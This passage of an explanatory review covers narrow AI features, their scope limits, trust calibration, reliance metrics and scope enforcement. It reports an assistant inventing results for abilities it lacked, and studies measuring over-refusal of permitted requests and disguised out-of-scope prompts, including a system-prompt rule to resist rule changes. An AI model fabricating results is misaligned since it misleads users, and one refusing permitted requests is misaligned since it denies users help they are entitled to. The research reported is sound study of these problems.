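# Narrow AI Features and the Disclosure of Their Limits: Effects on Reliability and User Trust

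## What a narrow AI feature is and what well-placed trust means

A narrow AI feature is a part of a software product that uses artificial intelligence for one task or a small group of related tasks, such as summarizing a document or suggesting the next word of a message. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, accepts requests on almost any subject. "Narrow" describes what the product offers and implies little about the underlying technology, since many narrow features run on the same models as the general assistants. The makers of these products decide how much a feature should do and how much to tell users about where it fails. Both decisions can affect how often the system is wrong and how well users can tell when it is.

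A tenant with a twelve-page lease to sign can paste it into a general assistant's chat box and type any request, such as to summarize the lease, say whether clause 9 is legal in Ohio, or help with a letter to the landlord. Alternatively, the tenant can open the lease in a document program and press a button labelled "Summarize this contract", which takes one kind of file and returns one kind of text. A feature's scope is the set of requests its makers intend it to handle. This button's scope is summaries, so the question about Ohio law is out of scope, and the tenant has nowhere to type it.

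The open box also gives the tenant more to do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses "gulf of envisioning" for the gap between what people want to do with such a system and the request they write. Older graphical programs had menus that showed what was possible. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), people struggle to find out what a conversational system can do when it lacks lasting cues of that kind.

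*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people prepared for a humanitarian negotiation from a file of 15 documents. One group worked without AI, one had an open chat assistant, and two had AI built into a framework that professional negotiators use, filled in either from the start or step by step as the person worked. The groups with AI covered more of what a thorough preparation should contain than the group without it, and the two structured groups covered more than the chat group. But the gains were in the areas the framework addressed. Participants got no better at covering the risks of a proposed package, and they seldom asked the AI to check or challenge its own analysis. So a structured feature can produce better work by improving the request, even if the underlying system makes just as many mistakes.

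A chat box does not reliably indicate a general product, either. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) finds the same linear chat format in the big assistants and in specialized applications such as Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user supplies.

### Four ways to narrow

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Given some words, it computes which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model from the "assistant", which is the whole deployed system, including its interface and settings. TheSERVICE studied was a free chat service that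 ran on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 but had no web search, file uploads or code execution. These were limits of the assistant, since during the same period OpenAI sold a version of GPT-4 that could run code.

Makers can set such limits in several ways. A system prompt is text that the maker places before the user's words in every conversation, such as an instruction to summarize contracts and decline everything else. With retrieval, software searches a chosen collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the request. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

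The most obvious way to narrow a feature is to give it fewer tasks. The contract button only summarizes, though the model behind it could also write a poem. Developers can set this limit easily with a system prompt, but removing the text box enforces it more firmly because users then can't ask for anything else.

The maker can also accept fewer kinds of input. If the button takes only typed leases in English, the model can't misread blurry phone photographs or handwritten amendments, because it never receives them. However, a tenant with a handwritten amendment gets no help.

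A maker can also limit the sources a feature draws on. A model trained on many leases may report a clause that leases usually contain but the tenant's lacks. To guard against this, the maker can use retrieval to supply passages from the tenant's lease alone, or from the lease and the state's tenancy law, and instruct the model to answer from those. This does much less to prevent the model from misreading a clause that is in the lease.

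Finally, the maker can allow the feature fewer actions or fewer forms of output. A feature that can read a lease but cannot sign, send or edit it may be wrong just as often, but each error can do less damage. If the output has a fixed form, such as the rent, the term and the notice period, each with a page number, the tenant can check a suspicious figure in seconds.

A product can be narrow in one of these respects and wide in the others. NotebookLM restricts the sources but leaves the tasks fairly open. Phone autocomplete works on messages about any topic but offers only a few words. We therefore can't predict much about a product's errors just from knowing that it is narrow. We also need to know which limit the maker has set.

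### Two claims that need different evidence

People who favor narrow features tend to claim both that such features make fewer errors and that users judge the features more accurately. The first claim is about actual competence, which a tester can measure without users by running the system on requests with known answers and counting the mistakes. The second is about perceived competence, and testing it requires a study of people. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) makes the same distinction between trustworthiness, a property of the system, and trust, an attitude of the user.

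A more accurate product can do more harm than a less accurate one if its users check its work less carefully. Suppose that in 100 leases, the contract button makes 3 serious errors and a general assistant makes 10. If users of the button stop reading their leases, all 3 errors get through. If users of the assistant are wary and catch 8 of its errors, only 2 get through.

There is also reason to expect the opposite pattern. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that a model's general-purpose nature can foster an "illusion of universal competence" that hides its weakness in particular fields. For example, an assistant that writes good poems and spreadsheet formulas may also seem reliable on tenancy law. This argument describes a risk without measuring how common the illusion is, and it leaves open whether a narrow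 label would dispel it.

A maker can lower a feature's error rate just by having it decline hard requests, so the error rate among answered requests (selective risk) means little without the share of requests answered (coverage).

### From autopilots to design guidelines

The idea that trust should match performance predates chatbots. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and particularly from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when an operator stops monitoring a system that still needs it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who have to run it, which can cause both misuse and disuse.

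False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000 and a warning sounds wrongly on one flight in 100. The crew will hear about ten false warnings for each true one. A crew that learns from experience to ignore the warning will also ignore it when the fault is real.

Trust that avoids both failures is usually called "calibrated trust." Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, trace the term to work by Muir in 1987 and define it as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and actual performance. Lee and See (2004) give the fullest account in *Trust in automation*. They open with accidents, including that of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. They contrast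 these with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behavior that trust guides but does not fully determine, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect it. A tenant whose landlord is waiting for a signature may act on the summary despite distrusting it.

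They also distinguish three aspects of the match between trust and capability. Calibration is whether trust is at the right level. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. It is poor if a user's trust barely changes when a system ranges from excellent to useless. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. A tenant with high functional specificity would trust the button about the rent but doubt it about the indemnity clause.

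In studies they review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar but separate controllers, which suggests that people can judge each function separately when the functions are visibly distinct. Predictability also mattered, since a small fault with erratic results affected trust more than a large constant error. The people in these studies were mostly running or monitoring a machine and could watch how it behaved over time, while someone who uses a feature to summarize one lease a year has far less chance to do so.

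Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They add that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be better, if people understand it well enough to use it properly. They offer this as a possibility for others to investigate, and it is the clearest early statement of the case for narrow features.

Fifteen years later Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, turned this kind of thinking into instructions for product teams. They gathered 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research papers and boiled them down to 18 guidelines. Then 49 practitioners looked for examples in 20 popular products, among them email, navigation and voice assistants. Three of the guidelines concern limits:

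- **Guideline 1:** "Make clear what the system can do."
- **Guideline 2:** Tell users how well it does those things, and so how often it is likely to be wrong.
- **Guideline 10:** "Scope services when in doubt."

Some of the practitioners confused the first two guidelines until Amershi and colleagues reworded both. The contract button shows the difference. Its label mostly meets guideline 1, but it doesn't meet guideline 2, because the tenant can't learn from it how often a summary omits an important clause. In the 2019 study, guideline 1 was widely followed, while guideline 2 was among those that practitioners found relevant but often violated.

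Even guideline 1 is hard to follow for a chat box. O'Brien and colleagues examined 11,429 programming conversations from the service described above and found 450 in which a user prompted the assistant as if it had an ability it lacked, such as opening a web page. Some of those users may only have been experimenting. But the assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations, and in others it made up a result as if it had complied. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that makers should use channels other than the conversation itself to tell users what an assistant can do.

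Guideline 10 is narrower than its title suggests, because it covers doubt about what the user wants but not doubt about whether an answer is correct. When the user's goal is unclear, the system should ask which meaning the user intended, or do less, as a phone keyboard does when it offers three or four words without inserting any. An early draft separately recommended falling back to a human where appropriate, but Amershi and colleagues found few applications of that recommendation and folded it into guideline 10. The final wording gives designers little advice on hand-off, the passing of a request to a person or another service.

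The study showed that practitioners could understand the guidelines and recognize them in real products. It did not test whether people rely more wisely on products that follow the guidelines, which would require measuring reliance.

### Measuring reliance with 100 answers

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions about leases and gets 80 right. A user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 14 of 20, or 70%.

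Both figures are necessary, because a user who rejected everything would have an over-reliance of zero but would get no benefit from the AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of job candidates, where a tester who counts the errors a candidate catches must also count the correct output the candidate leaves alone.

A second user has heard that the AI is right 80% of the time and accepts 80 of its 100 answers at random. On average, 64 of those will be right and 16 wrong. The rejected answers will also be right 80% of the time on average, so the user's choices don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A crude test that only compares the acceptance rate with the AI's accuracy would still rate this user's trust as perfectly calibrated, because both are 80%.

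On a yes-or-no question, rejecting one answer means choosing the other, so researchers can count how many questions each user finally gets right.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 5% | 70% | 82 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 20% | 80% | 68 |
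| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |

The random user does worse than someone who accepts every answer. The first user does best of the three despite an alarming over-reliance of 70%, but gets only two more answers right than the AI alone.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person picks the occasions. They count only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and they compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's score and B the person's actual score. Let Rm be the best score available to someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. Finally, let Δ be the gap between R and the better of the two scores that the AI and the person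 would get alone. Then:

- reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ
- discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

The lease example assumes that the users' own first answers always differ from the AI's and that the documents contain enough to settle every question. The AI alone scores 80 and the ideal is 100, so Δ is 20. The first user followed the AI 90 times. Even with perfect choices, someone who followed it that often would have accepted 10 wrong answers and scored 90. The reliance loss is (100 − 90)/20, or 0.5, and the discrimination loss is (90 − 82)/20, or 0.4. The random user followed the AI 80 times, which is the ideal rate, so the reliance loss is 0 and the discrimination loss is (100 − 68)/20, or 1.6. A total loss above 1 means that the user would have scored higher by following the AI every time.

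The two losses call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that figures on the AI's accuracy may help people whose general beliefs about it are mistaken. People who fail to weigh individual cases may need stronger incentives, or a better display of the evidence. So a limit statement giving a single average, such as "80% accurate", could lower the first user's acceptance rate to 80% without helping that user spot the wrong answers.

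Researchers do not agree on what should count as over-reliance. In a review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found ten that used the broad definition above and ten that used a stricter one, which takes account of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the strict version: over-reliance occurs when a person starts out right, gets wrong advice and changes to the wrong answer. Suppose that in 11 of the 14 cases where the first user accepted a wrong answer, the user was already wrong before seeing it. The AI then misled the user in only 3 of the 9 cases where the user started out right and the AI was wrong. The same behavior gives an over-reliance rate of 70% under the broad definition and 33% under the strict one.

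Published rates are therefore hard to compare. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of AI advisers. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice (under-reliance), and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right (over-reliance). But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance passed 10% when the AIs agreed with each other on a wrong answer.

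Asking people how much they trust a system does not solve this problem. Raees and Papangelis point out that users may report high trust in a system that agrees with them, whether or not they can tell its good advice from its bad. Twenty of the 22 experiments they reviewed relied on lay participants or crowd workers, so the results may not apply to a lawyer reading leases.

Open-ended answers are even harder to score. A user clearly accepts or rejects a yes-or-no answer, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that a user may take one sentence of a long reply and ignore the next, or absorb its framing over several turns without adopting any particular claim. They propose measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version, or whether the user achieved their goal. A contract summary falls between yes-or-no and open-ended answers, because a tester can check each statement against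 the lease. The tenant's wandering conversation with a general assistant may have no agreed list of right answers, and a tester cannot compute over-reliance in the 100-answer sense without one.

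## How narrowing the scope changes the error rate

A feature's error rate can fall because its answers improve or because the questions get easier. Excluding hard requests makes the questions easier without improving the answers. Fine-tuning, curated sources and shorter lists of instructions or tools can improve the answers. A maker can also test a narrow feature far more thoroughly than a general assistant. Testing shows the maker which errors remain, though it doesn't lower the error rate by itself.

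### Leaving out hard requests

Suppose a lease feature receives 1,000 requests. Half are for a summary, and the model gets 98% of those right. Another 30% are for a single term, such as the notice period, and it gets 95% right. The remaining 20% are about whether a clause is legal, and it gets 70% right. That makes 10 errors on summaries, 15 on terms and 60 on legal questions, for an overall error rate of 8.5%.

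If the maker drops the legal questions, the feature answers 800 requests and makes 25 errors, so its error rate falls to 3.1%. The model is the same, and a tenant who only wanted a summary still faces a 2% chance of error. Of the 200 tenants who no longer get an answer, 140 would have got a correct one.

Selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, has standard terms for this trade. The idea goes back to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the two definitions below. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers request x and 0 if it declines. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let E stand for the average over all requests. Then:

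- coverage = E[g(x)]
- selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Without the legal questions, the lease feature has a coverage of 0.8 and a selective risk of 0.025/0.8, or 3.1%. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a system can reach zero risk by rejecting everything.

The 3.1% figure applies to a perfect filter. An imperfect one might, for example, let through 30% of the legal questions and wrongly block 5% of everything else.

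| Design | Requests answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 1,000 | 85 | 100% | 8.5% |
| Drops legal questions, perfect filter | 800 | 25 | 80% | 3.1% |
| Drops legal questions, leaky filter | 820 | 42 | 82% | 5.1% |

The 60 legal questions that the filter fails to block are only 7% of the answered requests but produce 18 of the 42 errors. The 40 requests it wrongly blocks (over-refusals) barely affect the selective risk, which would be 5.0% without them, so a maker who watches only that number won't notice that about 39 tenants missed out on a correct answer.

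Dropping a whole type of request also loses correct answers, since the model gets most legal questions right. A perfect selector would decline only the 85 requests that the model gets wrong and answer the other 915. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) tried to get closer to this by deciding case by case. A trained image classifier declined any picture for which its top output score fell below a threshold. On a standard set of small photographs, its error rate was about 6.5% when it answered everything. Declining 15% of the pictures cut this to 1.5%, and declining 21% cut it to 0.9%.

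The gain depends on how well the confidence score ranks hard cases below easy ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two ways of scoring confidence on a larger and more difficult set of photographs, with the model answering for 60% of them in each case. The error rate on those answers was 10% with one method and more than 20% with the other.

### Adapting the system to the task

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to answer the same request correctly. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They trained a family of small language models, Lang1, on a mix of hospital records and web text. They then gave the models five prediction tasks based on patients' notes: whether the patient will return within 30 days, whether they will die in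 the hospital, how long the stay will last, how serious their chronic illnesses are, and whether the insurer will deny the claim.

Each model's score is its AUROC, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 50%. Without fine-tuning, the best model reached 94.2% on predicting deaths, but scores on the other four tasks ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%. The untuned models included DeepSeek R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Lang1 itself. As its specialized training went on, Lang1 got better at reading comprehension, but its hospital predictions stayed near chance.

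Fine-tuning on the recorded outcomes of past patients made the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 better than the best untuned model on every task, by 1.7 points on predicting deaths and 23.7 points on predicting insurance denials. It also beat the general models that Jiang and colleagues had fine-tuned, one of them 70 times larger, by 3.6 to 6.8 points.

The comparison with the larger model was not quite even, because memory limits forced the researchers to tune only a small set of parameters added to it, while they tuned all of Lang1's. The general models are also well behind today's. However, a newer general model still could not have been trained on a hospital's private records, and web text probably contains little about which claims an insurer will deny. By contrast, a general model has probably been trained on many leases, so the maker of a lease feature should expect a smaller gain.

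The study also shows how narrow the tuning has to be. Jiang and colleagues tuned some copies of Lang1 on one task and another copy on all five:

| Task | No fine-tuning | Tuned on this task only | Tuned on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 30 days | 48% | 77% | 76% |
| Death in hospital | 56% | 96% | 95% |
| Length of stay | 55% | 77% | 76% |
| Chronic illness | 54% | 90% | 90% |
| Insurance denial | 43% | 87% | 88% |

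The copies trained on a single task were never more than a point better than the one trained on all five. Almost all of the gain came from training on the right task rather than from leaving out the other four. Some tasks also helped each other. Tuning on 30-day returns alone raised the score on deaths from 56% to 84%, though tuning on insurance denials alone lowered it to 30%.

Older work on clinical language has mixed results. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models trained on clinical text beat general ones that had used similar amounts of computing. But a model trained on published medical research failed to beat much smaller clinical models, so training on text from the right field isn't enough if that text doesn't resemble what the feature will read. *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search* (2024) found that general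 models beat clinical ones at short searches of clinical text.

Curated sources can improve answers without any change to the model, partly because the model has less to search through. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models an invented encyclopedia and asked for facts from it. At lengths up to about 64,000 tokens (word fragments), each model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 got between 67% and 87% right, depending on the text's layout. In one layout, three quarters of its failures were replies that the information was insufficient, although the answer was in the text.

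Retrieving more passages can also lower accuracy. In *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), a search that returned 100 items almost always included a relevant one, but the model's accuracy was 10 to 16 points lower than with 10 items. A twelve-page lease is only perhaps 8,000 tokens, so a button that reads only the lease gains little from avoiding long inputs. A feature that searches all of a state's tenancy law can gain more from a well-chosen collection.

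### The theoretical argument over specialization

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that specialized AI systems should, in principle, outperform general ones. They start from Wolpert and Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. An algorithm does well on some problems by making assumptions that fail on others. They add that any system has finite resources, so the more tasks it must cover, the less it can devote to each. Tasks can also interfere with each other during training and reduce performance, which researchers call negative transfer. Their main practical example is AlphaFold, which was built to predict the shapes of proteins and greatly improved on earlier methods.

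The theorem proves less than it may seem to, because it covers all possible problems, and most of those have no pattern to learn. Requests to a lease feature and an email feature have far more in common, since both require understanding English, dates and who owes what to whom. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that joint training can help when tasks share structure like this. AlphaFold shows how much a specialized model can achieve, but a fair test would compare it with a broad model that had the same resources.

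They also report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who say the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that when these are limited, people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The maker of a lease feature only needs to know whether training on other ordinary tasks makes a model better or worse with leases.

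Good evidence supports the case for breadth. *Intensive Care as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2024) attributes the success of generalist models to subtasks that many tasks share. For example, a model that can predict sepsis has learned something useful for predicting death. Training Lang1 on 30-day returns made it better at predicting deaths, which fits this account. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes another case, the instruction-following model FLAN. After fine-tuning on more than 60 tasks, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks, all of types that its fine-tuning had not included.

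Wasi (2026) argues in *Position* that biomedical language processing needs specialized models because the risks are high. High risks make accuracy more important, but they don't show which kind of model is more accurate.

Lang1 is not purely a specialist model, because Jiang and colleagues trained it on equal parts hospital notes and web text before tuning it. They found that including the web text did little harm. The hospital results therefore support adding task-specific tuning to broad training when the maker has good records of the right answers.

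### Fewer instructions and tools

The maker of a general assistant has to write instructions for many situations, while the maker of a single-task feature needs instructions only for that task. *AGENTIF* (2025) examined instructions from real agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and contained about 12 constraints each. According to Kutomanov, even the best model in that study satisfied every constraint in fewer than 30% of cases.

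Models have improved quickly on the simplest test of this kind. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68%. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that newer models included all 500. GPT 5.5 still included 99% of the words as the list grew to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss some at around 750.

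Including a given word is an unusually easy instruction, though, and models still have trouble following mixed instructions. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined rules about format, length, wording and content. With a single rule, three models each complied about 96% of the time. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

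No model could have avoided all of that decline, because Anand and Chattaraj drew the rules at random and some contradict each other. A reply can't, for example, have both at most 50 words and at least 150. Of the 231 possible pairs of rules, 15 were impossible to satisfy together. About 12% of the remaining pairs failed together much more often than their separate failure rates would predict. The worst rule, which required the reply to be in JSON, a rigid data format, was incompatible with nine others. In one reply to eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, which broke four of the other rules without causing an error message.

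Eliav used a stricter measure, the share of replies that obeyed every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 managed this in 94% of replies with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. This share can fall quickly as rules are added even if the model rarely breaks any one of them. A model that obeys each rule 99% of the time, with independent failures, will obey all 40 in only 67% of replies. Under the same assumption of independence, Sonnet 5's results imply that it obeyed each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules and 96.5% with 40. So its reliability on each rule also dropped, although the extra rules were simple ones about words to include or avoid.

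Researchers disagree about how much of the decline comes from conflicts. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 14 models on text and found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent. Vasileva attributes the decline to individual failures compounding, and finds that models become unreliable beyond five or six constraints. Kutomanov removed conflicts by using rules that each replaced one word with another, and still found a limit. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, handled 37 or 38 such rules with 95% of the replacements correct, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. Conflicts can't explain that result, but they probably matter more in a long prompt that several teams have added to over time.

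Some instructions are also much harder to follow than others. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always included a title when asked, but met an exact character count only 62% of the time. Removing one hard instruction, or one that conflicts with several others, may reduce errors more than removing ten easy ones.

Adding tools has a similar effect, since the model has to pick the right one from a list of descriptions. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% from a list of 640. According to Anthropic's *Tool search* documentation for Claude, accuracy declines once more than 30 to 50 tools are loaded.

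However, a product can show the model fewer tools without offering users less. In internal tests, Anthropic let its models search a large tool library and load only the tools each request needed. Accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the later Opus 4.5, which started higher and improved less. Because the full library remained available, general assistants can also get much of the benefit that a narrow feature gets from a short tool list.

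A search that selects tools for a model can leave out the right one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of tools whose length varied with the request against a fixed list of five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time with the varying lists, which were usually shorter, and 87.1% with the fixed ones. But in a separate test with a catalog of 3,251 tools, the varying lists contained the right tool 61.9% of the time and the fixed lists 64.7%. A lease feature with three tools can avoid this problem by always showing the model all three.

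### Testing more deeply

If a feature fails on a share p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% for a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%. More generally, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. This is the zero-failure case of the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used to guarantee error rates. One failure in the 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the tester then needs about 475 tests in total, with no second failure, to bring it back under 1%.

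If a button that only summarizes leases passes 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. Supporting the same claim for each of a product's twenty request types takes 6,000 tests. If the tester instead spreads 300 tests evenly over the twenty types, each type gets 15, and 15 passes only show that its failure rate is below about 18%. The 300 passes together still support an average failure rate under 1%, but one type could fail 18% of the time while the average stays below 1%. Being 95% confident that all twenty claims are true at once takes about 600 tests per type, or 12,000 in total. A general assistant has no fixed list of request types, so no number of tests can support this claim for every type it accepts.

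The arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real requests and are independent of each other. Three hundred questions about the same lease are far from independent. Results can also depend on how a task is worded. Kutomanov describes a study by Dong et al. that credited a model with a task only if it also passed several close variants. Scores fell by 18% for GPT-5, the most robust model, and by up to 62% for others.

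The grading also has to be reliable. Kutomanov reports that in *When Instructions Multiply*, the share of replies that followed all ten instructions was 66% when another model graded them and 21% when a program did. A program can grade a lease feature that fills in fixed fields, but open-ended advice usually needs a human or a model to grade it, which makes thousands of tests either expensive or less trustworthy. The maker also has to rerun the tests whenever the underlying model changes, because the old version's passes don't guarantee that the new version will pass.

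## How a feature is kept within its scope

The contract button stays within its scope because the tenant cannot type requests into it. If its maker adds a text box labelled "Ask about this lease", tenants can also ask the model for poems and legal opinions, so the maker needs a way to decline those requests. The feature should answer "When does the lease end?" and decline "Write a poem for my sister". It should also decline "Is clause 9 legal in Ohio?", which is harder to catch because it resembles the questions the feature is meant to answer.

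An out-of-scope answer can cause trouble even if it is correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant that only explains the settings of a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, an accurate reply could still break regulations or professional rules. But a maker who guards against this too strictly will also block ordinary in-scope questions, such as those tenants ask a lease assistant about their leases.

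### The older approach: lists of intents

Before general models, a chatbot's designer listed the intents it could handle, such as "check my balance", and wrote a reply for each. A classifier scored every message against each intent. If no score reached a threshold, the chatbot could ask for clarification or hand the conversation to a person. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's version, on a platform with more than 10,000 customers. The default threshold was 0.2, and few designers tried to tune it.

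Researchers tested such systems on datasets like CLINC150, a 2019 dataset with 150 intents plus requests that fit none of them. Qian and colleagues found a weakness that recurs in newer methods. They trained one classifier with "out of scope" as an extra category, mostly using examples close to the chatbots' own topics. It caught 93% of new out-of-scope requests on such topics but only 33% of requests from unrelated fields, which are normally easier to spot. The classifier had learned to recognize requests like its training examples rather than out-of-scope requests in general.

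### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest way to keep a general model within scope is to add a line to the system prompt, such as "Answer only questions about what this lease contains, and decline everything else." The model processes this instruction and the tenant's message as one text. It decides whether to answer or decline only by generating a reply, so the feature's maker has no score or threshold to adjust. The model may still answer out-of-scope questions, because its developer trained it to help with almost anything.

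In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a travel booker, and ran each on 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each assistant received 50 in-scope questions in each of three languages. The out-of-scope requests were 3,351 exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, given both in plain form and reworded to look like in-scope requests.

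Let A be the percentage of in-scope requests that the model accepts, and let R be the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised out-of-scope requests. The score is their harmonic mean:

- score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of a model's acceptance rate for in-scope requests and its average refusal rate for out-of-scope ones, so a model that accepts or refuses everything scores zero. In English, Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of in-scope requests. It refused 99.32% of plain out-of-scope requests and 28.70% of disguised ones, an average of 64.01%. Its score is therefore 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01), or 77.77.

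Lei and colleagues also tested six closed models in English. The table ranks five of these and three of the open models (Mistral, Qwen and Llama) by score. All the scores date from 2025.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Disguised out-of-scope refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
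| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |

Mistral 24B outscores Qwen-3 235B, but it refuses more than a quarter of the requests it should answer. Suppose a feature gets 950 in-scope requests and 50 undisguised out-of-scope ones. At these rates, Qwen would wrongly refuse 9 requests and Mistral 255, and both would catch essentially all of the 50. If all 50 were disguised, Qwen would answer 36 of them and Mistral 12. Mistral would then give 24 fewer out-of-scope answers than Qwen but wrongly refuse 246 more requests. To prefer Mistral, the maker would have to consider an out-of-scope answer about ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

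The test also leaves out most requests that are hard to classify. Exam questions on astronomy have little to do with banking, and Lei and colleagues kept an in-scope question only if three annotators all agreed that it belonged. Few requests in either set resemble the one about Ohio law, so a maker should expect more errors of both kinds near the edge of a real feature's scope.

Some of Mistral's over-refusal came from the system prompt. Lei and colleagues split the prompts into eight parts and added one part at a time. With only the first part, Mistral accepted 91% of in-scope requests and refused 7% of disguised requests. The largest change came with the fifth part, which in the published prompts tells the assistant to resist attempts to change its rules. It raised the refusal of disguised requests from 31% to 72% and lowered in-scope acceptance from 88% to 82%. The last three parts raised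 the refusal rate by only 4 points and lowered acceptance to 72%.

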